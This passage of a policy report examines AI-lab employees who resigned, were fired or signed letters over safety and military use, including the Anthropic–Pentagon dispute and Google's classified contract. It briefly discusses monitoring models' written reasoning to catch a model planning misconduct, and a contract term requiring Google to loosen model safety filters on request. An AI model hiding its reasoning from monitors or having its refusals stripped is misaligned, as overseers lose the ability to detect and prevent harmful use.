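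Coxon's case is borderline because he disclosed private conversations but nothing about how Anthropic's models worked. He told WIRED that he had heard colleagues at Anthropic use the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also said that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted in private that they were afraid. A senior colleague soon confirmed the main claim in public anyway.

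None of the eight is reported to have published an internal document or described the design of an unreleased model. Even if they were a random sample of people who leave over safety, the true share who publish such secrets could be as high as 31 percent. At that rate, there would still be a 5 percent chance that none of the eight had done so. But the sample isn't random, because all eight chose to speak under their own names, and someone who plans to leak a secret has good reason to avoid the attention that a public resignation draws.

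One technical secret did apparently leak in the same weeks. On 1 September the technology site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story confused, but the company opened an investigation into the leak. Nobody has publicly identified the source.

A researcher who fears a race may also have a reason to keep technical secrets, because sharing a better method with a rival company could speed up AI development that she already thinks is too fast. She could still report a treaty violation by telling an inspector that a prohibited training run existed, without explaining how it worked.

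### Testimony to legislatures

Saunders testified at a Senate hearing on 17 September 2024, alongside Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already heard from industry leaders and wanted to hear from people who had seen from inside how companies dealt with safety. Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's security was a disclosure, but a lawful one, and obstructing testimony to Congress is a federal crime.

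On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and heard from former staff. Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Kokotajlo, who put most of his wealth at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, spoke by video link, as did Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind. Turner said that the United States was creating its own adversary at home by building misaligned AI.

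Press accounts of the hearing describe warnings and criticism of the companies' culture but no confidential facts. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The council may therefore have received statements that the public does not know about, and these could contain much more.

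The council was also considering bills to protect whistleblowers and to give them a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. A share of the fines might persuade an employee to report violations even if it meant losing a lot of equity. It would not help against a covert government program, because a government is unlikely to impose fines over a program it ordered.

### Aschenbrenner and the case for a national project

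OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He said that after a major security incident he sent the memo to members of the board, and management gave him a formal warning. By his account, OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking, and the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal.

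That month he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. He argued that AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and then quickly surpass them, and that private companies could not protect such systems from China. He thought the US government needed to take charge through a national project, with the leading researchers moving into secure facilities, and he expected this to happen.

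Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo worked at the same company, left it in the same month and agreed that general AI might be only a few years away. Kokotajlo asked for more openness, while Aschenbrenner wanted much stricter secrecy because the danger he stressed most was that an authoritarian state might build it first. His argument resembles the one Zarkesh noticed at Anthropic, that if our side is the most responsible, keeping it ahead is the safest thing to do, but Aschenbrenner applied it to a country instead of a company.

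An engineer who shared Aschenbrenner's views might join a covert program out of concern for safety, and might then see reporting to an international inspector as much the same as the theft he warned about. He was evidently willing to defy an employer, since he had gone over his managers' heads when he thought the danger justified it. But he did so to protect secrets from a foreign state, while a treaty body would need someone willing to reveal secrets to foreigners.

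### Three researchers who stayed

Three safety researchers at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, publicly criticized the industry while they worked there. On 10 September 2026 Balesni posted that he was at OpenAI and thought AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans. Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Both posts appear in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers by early October.

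They had been trying to preserve people's ability to read AI models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which sometimes lets people catch a model planning something it should not do. Newer designs might do more of this reasoning internally. By August, Balesni and others had drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue such designs. He says that OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets first. Korbak, who had worked with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also communicated with Greenblatt, partly through the messaging app Signal.

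After The Information published its story about Astra, OpenAI's investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Neither side has published enough to show who is right.

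The dispute may discourage colleagues from speaking up, whichever side is right. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in which the three said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had made others less willing to disagree openly. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer, asked about the firings at the New York hearing, said she had not been involved but that the company had strong policies against retaliation.

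METR's role was close to that of a treaty inspector. OpenAI invited METR in, and Korbak says that talking to it was his job, yet he lost that job in a dispute over how he had communicated. Anthropic later gave METR staff access similar to an employee's and told its employees to share information with them, except on subjects such as the design of its models. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on what staff may tell auditors. Inspections under a treaty would need such rules too, because without them an honest engineer could not tell whether answering an inspector's question would breach secrecy.

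### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, before Coxon's resignation and the dismissals at OpenAI, an open letter to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared with more than 1,100 signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The Journal reported in its investigation that Wang and other staff at major AI developers had signed what is evidently the same letter, and that they wanted an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up.

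This is many more names than the 13 on the "right to warn" letter, but employees take little risk by signing something their company supports, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would defy the company over safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 percent of a lab's staff would do so. If the company endorses a letter, and 90 percent of this defiant group and 80 percent of everyone else sign it, then 2.2 percent of the signers belong to the defiant group. If the company forbids staff to sign, and 30 percent of the defiant group and 1 percent of everyone else sign anyway, the share is 38 percent.

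The earliest signers may have taken a greater risk if they signed before learning of their employers' support. Even then, they were asking their own government to act, so they did not have to choose between their country and the rest of the world.

The letter is better evidence of motive. If a government joined an agreement to slow AI and then secretly broke it, people who had publicly asked for such an effort would probably think the breach was wrong. But their signatures don't show whether they would take a personal risk to expose it.

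### Credible signals or lost witnesses

Economists call a signal credible when it would not be worth sending for someone who did not mean it. A worker who resigns gives up *c*, such as salary and unvested shares, and may gain *b*, such as fame or a better job. If she sincerely objects, she also gains *v*, the value of acting on her conscience. An insincere worker leaves when *b* > *c*, and a sincere one leaves when *b* + *v* > *c*. A resignation therefore separates the sincere from the insincere only when *b* < *c* < *b* + *v*.

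By this standard Coxon's exit is fairly credible, because he could have waited two months for his first shares and then said the same things. The attention he received makes this less clear, though he could not have counted on 115 million views. Leike gave up much less by leaving, since a rival soon hired him, but he plainly had grounds for complaint. Landymore is more skeptical of resignation letters in general and says they often serve as advertisements for the person leaving or for a new company.

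Departures can also put pressure on the labs. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff should object loudly from inside and sometimes quit and speak out. He thinks companies fear that their employees will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. The events of September 2026 give this view some support, although the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many people and executives may have been moving toward a slowdown anyway.

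On the opposite reading, which is in line with Hirschman's argument about exit, resignations remove the people most likely to speak from inside. If ten people in a secret program each had an independent one in five chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 89 percent. If seven of them resigned before the violation began, that chance would fall to 49 percent. The program's managers could lower the chance of a report by letting unhappy staff resign, without identifying or threatening anyone.

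People who leave take their knowledge with them, and former employees provided most of the public criticism described here. Leaving can even make someone more critical. Zarkesh writes that hundreds of conversations outside Anthropic strengthened the reservations that had led him to go. But their knowledge soon goes out of date, especially since the field changes from month to month and they don't see what a lab trains after they leave. Someone who leaves classified work also can't discuss it freely with outsiders, so she would miss conversations like the ones Zarkesh had.

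The second reading seems more important for treaty verification. A public resignation can warn people about a known company, but an inspector looking for a hidden program needs someone who is still inside when the violation happens or who left very recently.

### Quiet exits and silent objectors

Several of these resignations nearly passed without public comment. Adler waited more than two months before speaking, Zarkesh waited three, and Coxon at first intended to leave without saying anything. Others presumably left for similar reasons and never said so. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI without a public statement. His objection became known only when an internal message came out in which he accused the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm.

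No frontier lab is known to publish how many of its safety staff leave or why. Without those figures, nobody can calculate what fraction of worried employees resign, or what fraction of those who resign speak out. Zarkesh says that few people leave Anthropic, which could mean that most of its staff are content, think they can do more good from inside, or are waiting for their shares.

Objectors who stay are even harder to count. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, saw this open support from current staff as the main difference from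 earlier resignations. Hubinger could say this and keep his job, perhaps because Anthropic's leaders say similar things. Employees whose managers would not tolerate their views are much harder to learn about. Four people then at OpenAI signed the 2024 letter anonymously, and the public still does not know who they were or whether they have since left.

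## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, early 2026

Most of the dissenters described so far objected to something their own employer was doing. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US government, so its employees could both oppose the Pentagon and support their company. Staff at Google and OpenAI were in a harder position, because their leaders were negotiating over the terms that Anthropic had rejected. Within two weeks, nearly 900 of them signed a letter asking their companies to refuse those terms too.

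### What the Pentagon asked for

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of it undisputed. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

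The Pentagon at first accepted the limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Such terms, usually called "any lawful use" terms, let the government use a model for any purpose it judges legal, even if the company's own policy forbids it. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (which the government now also calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put such wording into every AI contract.

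Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare on its own, because a mistake could be so grave. Anthropic also believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a use could be legal and still do what the company wanted to prevent. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

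Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

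Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply-chain risk. The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026).

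### The lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a broader supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
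| Early ruling | Blocked the label on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | Struck down the label on 27 August | Upheld the label 2–1 on 25 September |
| Position in late November | Label set aside, with further appeals possible | Label in force, with Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided |

Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing the government, and that this violated the First Amendment. The officials first argued that the company might interfere with Claude after installing it on a national security system. By August they had largely abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon also kept negotiating immediately after the designation and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

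In the D.C. Circuit, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term.

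Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018.

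The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Even so, it went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and on 3 December its representatives joined other AI companies at a meeting with the administration about a voluntary safety accord.

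### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On 26 February, the day Amodei refused, employees of Google and OpenAI were already signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight".

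The signers thought the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival, but if every capable company refuses, the Pentagon has to bargain. By signing, employees could show colleagues at both companies how much support a refusal would have. The plan had an obvious weakness, because Elon Musk's xAI had agreed earlier that week to work with the Pentagon on classified systems.

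The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. They verified that each signer was a current employee but let signers withhold their names from the public. About half had withheld their names when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Press reports do not explain how the organizers checked employment, which matters because anonymous signers had to trust the organizers with their identities.

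| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, evening | Over 160 | Over 40 | Over 200 |
| 27 February | Almost 400 | Over 50 | Over 450 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Nearly 900 |

The first row comes from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the second from Engadget and the last from Nolan. The total had therefore passed 360 at some point on 27 February. The exact figures for 28 February come from weaker sources, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) and WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, but they fit the trend. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the total at almost a thousand.

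By 28 February, about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's employees and at least 0.9 percent of OpenAI's had signed, based on Axios's figures of nearly 200,000 staff at Alphabet and fewer than 10,000 at OpenAI. If OpenAI had only 5,000 employees, its share would be 1.9 percent. The higher rate at OpenAI is unsurprising because many Alphabet employees do work that has nothing to do with AI.

A far smaller share of Google's employees signed the 2026 letter than in 2018, when 4.7 percent of Alphabet's staff signed the letter against Maven. Even if all of the nearly 900 signers on 10 March had worked at Google, they would have been less than half a percent of Alphabet's staff. The difference in signatures does not reliably measure how many fewer employees objected, because the Maven letter circulated inside Google for weeks and concerned Google's own contract, while outsiders organized the 2026 letter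 and the dispute began over another company's product. Employees had also lost many of the internal mailing lists that had spread news of Maven. Still, the low share is consistent with the view that resistance to military work had weakened.

### The letter to Jeff Dean and the court brief

More than 100 Google AI employees sent a separate letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*, which cites the New York Times, they wanted Google to adopt the same two limits for its own model, Gemini. Writing internally to a sympathetic senior colleague probably carried less risk than signing a public letter. But the signers all worked on AI, and Google would find them harder to replace than most employees.

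Dean and more than 30 other employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, hours after the company sued. They argued that punishing one of the leading US AI companies would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a brief that employees of the two companies filed in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March "in their personal capacities".

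The brief's signers were helping a competitor of their employers, which suggests that company loyalty did not decide their position. They also appealed to patriotism, arguing that the government's action would weaken the United States. A researcher could sincerely make that argument and still be unwilling to help a foreign inspector.

### OpenAI's agreement and Kalinowski's resignation

OpenAI's leaders initially seemed to agree with the signers. On 27 February Sam Altman told employees that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic and that it was working on its own Pentagon contract. An OpenAI employee who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" at that point was asking Altman to do what he had just said he would do, so signing was fairly safe.

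OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. Nolan reported that OpenAI had seemingly accepted the terms Anthropic rejected. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and said Altman's public statements were "straight up lies". But in principles published in July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts allowed no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

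On paper, those bans cover at least as much as Anthropic's two limits. How much they restrict in practice depends on who decides whether a use counts as mass surveillance. If the government decides, and asks only whether the use is legal, the bans may add little to existing law, which was Anthropic's main worry. OpenAI's short summary leaves this unclear.

OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement after just over a year in the job, according to Nolan. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected partly to how OpenAI made the decision, and her published reasons contained no confidential details of the contract. WrittenlyHub reports that two OpenAI researchers also publicly criticized the agreement without leaving.

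One resignation among fewer than 10,000 employees is a rate of at least 0.01 percent, close to the 0.014 percent at Alphabet over Maven. One case is too few for a real comparison, and others may have left quietly. But as in 2018, people were far more willing to sign a letter than to quit.

### Two limits, and not an end to defense work

In 2018, the employees who wrote to Google's chief executive asked him to promise that the company would never build warfare technology. The signers of 2026 asked for only two limits and would have let their companies do any other defense work. Their limit on weapons fits the surveys of 2019 to 2021, in which respondents objected most strongly to lethal uses without human supervision.

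A narrow demand is easier to support. Engineers who want the armed forces to have good software and companies already selling to the Pentagon could sign in 2026 but not in 2018. Another group of tech workers wanted more, demanding that Google, Microsoft and Amazon reject the Pentagon's advances altogether and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. In April more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse all classified work, but Google then agreed to "any lawful use" terms of its own.

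Neither limit has much to do with losing control of advanced AI, so an employee could support both and still see nothing wrong with a secret training run that a treaty prohibited.

### The government's case

The administration argued that elected officials, not a company or its staff, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Trump put this crudely, saying a "woke company" would not dictate how the armed forces fight. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the argument more carefully. The institute's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. They added that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

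Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and they did not choose the employees who signed the letters. Companies can also be wrong about war. If every supplier attached its own conditions, commanders might have to learn a different set of rules for each piece of software. Altman made a related point, saying it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

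In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits on these uses would have barely restricted the Pentagon, and the quarrel was mainly about who had the right to set them. But in November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits that Lin found Anthropic had insisted on keeping.

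The democratic argument is a good reason to let the Pentagon choose another supplier. Lin agreed it was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to make the switch easier. The argument is a weaker reason to punish a company that stated its conditions openly, because declining to sell something is not the same as controlling the buyer. The D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could build its preferences into the next one, while the military cannot keep using an old version forever. That is a legitimate worry about depending on Anthropic, but changing suppliers would deal with it.

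The argument settles even less for an individual employee, because it supports officials' authority over military policy but does not oblige any particular engineer to help carry that policy out. It would also be weaker for a covert program that broke a treaty, because voters cannot hold officials to account for decisions the officials have hidden.

### Open defiance and secrecy

Anthropic defied an explicit government demand, under a deadline, with contracts worth up to $200 million at stake. Hundreds of people at rival companies publicly supported it, though many did so anonymously. Loyalty to country evidently does not stop all AI workers from opposing their government on a military question, at least when they believe they are defending their country's democratic values.

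Anthropic's employees faced the easiest choice, because loyalty to the company, to colleagues and to the company's stated principles all favored resisting the Pentagon, and the company paid the lawyers. Nobody appears to have counted how many employees agreed with Amodei. Staff at Google and OpenAI took somewhat more risk, but they acted as a group and their leaders had expressed sympathy.

Almost everything in the dispute also happened in public. The signers did not need to reveal secrets, because Anthropic and Hegseth had already made their positions public. People "familiar with the matter" told reporters about the negotiations in January and February, but they could have come from either side. The emails between Amodei and Michael became public lawfully, as part of the court record.

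On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of its technology in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and said this made him worry that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

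The government cited the executive's question, whatever it was, as a reason to exclude the whole company. The executive had asked a business partner through an ordinary working relationship, and had not exposed the operation to the public or to another state. Employees who saw the consequences might hesitate to ask similar questions, even though asking is often the only way for someone outside a classified program to learn what it is doing.

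## Google's classified contract and the protests against it, 2026

On 27 April 2026, hundreds of Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They argued that the company could not see what anyone did with its models on a classified network, so it could not stop uses it objected to. Google seems to have signed a contract for classified work the same day.

The Pentagon was already using Google's AI for unclassified work. It had offered its staff Gemini, Google's main family of models, since December 2025. In March, Google added AI agents for jobs such as summarizing meetings and building budgets, and Emil Michael said that month that classified and top secret work would follow. Google employees learned mostly from the press how far the talks had progressed.

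### The letter to Pichai

The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* cites Bloomberg's count of more than 580 signatures on the petition, including over 20 from directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The Washington Post saw a copy with more than 600, many from Google DeepMind, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. The total had reached about 1,000 by early May, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Two thirds of the early signers let the organizers name them, and the rest asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

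The 600 signers were about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's staff and 1,000 were about 0.5 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for the letter against Maven. The February letter supporting Anthropic is closer in size, with about 800 signers from Google. Its signers asked for only two limits on military use, while the April signers wanted Google to refuse all classified work. The broader demand attracted roughly as many people, perhaps because it concerned their own company's contract.

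### What Google signed

A person familiar with the matter leaked the contract's terms to The Information, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarizes the resulting report. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help it adjust their safety filters on request. Both parties agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight", but Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions.

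Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said the words "should not be used for" carry no legal weight, so the Pentagon could ignore them without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily mean that a person approves each strike. Bullock also thought Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's, which seemed to include a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

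The Decoder reports that Google signed the contract on 27 April, the day of the letter. This fits the account in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) by Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind. In an entry dated 27 April, he writes that he heard the news at 11:45 p.m. through a group on the messaging app Signal. If he was at home in California, it was already 28 April in Washington, which could explain any reports that give the later date. The signing is therefore more likely to have happened on 27 April than on 28 April, though neither Google nor the Pentagon seems to have published the date.

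Google confirmed that a deal existed, calling it an extension of an agreement from November. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Reports of the deal's detailed wording still rely on The Information's unnamed source, whose affiliation is unknown.

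The unidentified source disclosed confidential information about a contract for classified work, and told Google's employees more than their managers had. Turner says the company never announced the deal internally, and in early May many staff still had not heard of it. But the source revealed how the Pentagon was allowed to use the models, which is much less sensitive than how it was using them.

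### The argument about classified networks

The signers argue first that Google cannot monitor a model on a network isolated from the internet. Managers replied that Google was only providing "API access" to its commercial models, including on Google's own infrastructure. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and the company running the model can normally inspect those requests. Turner suspects that the Pentagon instead has servers running Gemini inside its own secure data centers, so its requests never reach Google. His guess is a good one because rules isolate secret networks from commercial ones. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude either.

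Isolating the network need not prevent all monitoring, because inspectors with clearances could work inside it. Turner had drafted a 25-page framework under which a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check how the military used the company's AI for targeting. The leaked terms don't provide for such an auditor. The signers therefore seem to have been right about this contract, but their claim was too broad for classified work in general.

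They also assumed that nothing else would reliably restrain the Pentagon. Its officials answered that "all lawful uses" would still have to comply with US law and military procedures. But legal experts told Nolan that the law lets agencies buy data about Americans from brokers and analyze it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. Specialists in international law had also questioned military actions that the administration considered legal, including strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. The model itself could be another safeguard, because if it was trained to refuse certain requests, it would refuse them even on an isolated network, but Google weakened that safeguard when it agreed to adjust the filters.

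No report has shown that the Pentagon used Google's models in the ways the signers feared. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that press accounts do not establish that these models independently select targets. The signers could reply that outsiders would not know if the models did.

They concluded that Google could "guarantee" it did not become associated with such harms only by rejecting all classified work. That is a very high standard. Refusal would keep Google out of secret operations, including harmless ones, and the Pentagon could still buy from other companies. Turner thought the letter drew the wrong line, but he signed it because he preferred that line to none. His own framework would have allowed missile defense, logistics and much intelligence work, but barred AI that chose targets without human control or profiled people who were not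 under investigation.

The Pentagon objected to any such list, arguing that companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in wartime or while preparing for war. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, defended military work differently in an interview that Turner quotes, saying that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. Turner answers that a company can accept this and still choose which uses to support. That is true in principle, but the Pentagon had just expelled Anthropic for insisting on such a choice, so Google might have had to give up the contract.

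### Who could report a misuse

If Google's staff cannot see how the Pentagon uses their models, they cannot report misuse. They could still disclose that a contract exists, as The Information's source did, or warn that its terms are too loose. The witnesses to a particular operation would be soldiers, intelligence analysts and contractors with clearances, who are subject to secrecy law and have not joined any of these protests.

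Because Google promised to adjust filters, some engineers might learn a little about how the military used Gemini. A request to stop Gemini from refusing a certain type of question would suggest what the military wanted to ask, though probably not why. An engineer with a clearance who maintained the servers might learn more.

This matters most for an agreement that restricts how states use AI. An agreement that limits training would have more potential witnesses inside companies, because engineers training a large model would almost certainly know they were doing so.

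### Four resignations

Turner tried for months to stop the deal before he left. He organized the February petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and says it collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. He thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might give way if a few people it could not replace threatened to quit. Dean was the obvious candidate. Turner had lunch with him in March and sent the framework to Hassabis in April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who, as far as Turner could tell, never evaluated it. Meanwhile, senior managers kept telling him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

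He was one of the most determined objectors at Google, but he kept most of the company's confidences. Throughout the campaign he refused to talk to journalists, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from inside. The essay he published after leaving quotes no private remarks without permission.

| Person and job | Departure | Main objection | Known cost | Non-public information released |
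|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, DeepMind research scientist | June | No binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance | His job; he was unemployed when he wrote about it | How managers handled his proposals, in outline |
| René Mayrhofer, director for Android platform security | Farewell letter in May; notice period apparently lasting until August | Pacifism, and the danger to Europeans | A senior post, though he had a tenured professorship | None reported |
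| Andreas Kirsch, DeepMind senior research scientist | Early October | Inadequate oversight of military use | A research job | A clause in his confidentiality agreement |
| Sofia Liguori, DeepMind research engineer | 20 October | Work for the US and Israeli militaries | A research job | The terms of her employment contract |

Mayrhofer told colleagues on 18 May that he was leaving, but the press did not report it until June. He wrote that he had long ago decided not to work for armed forces engaged in offensive warfare, and that the deal meant Google's AI would likely "be used directly against me and mine", according to Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*. He could return to his professorship in Austria. For Europeans like Mayrhofer and Liguori, an Italian who lives in London, loyalty to country could also be a reason to object to an American military contract. But the US government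 rarely clears foreigners for secret work, so few people in their position would work on a covert American program.

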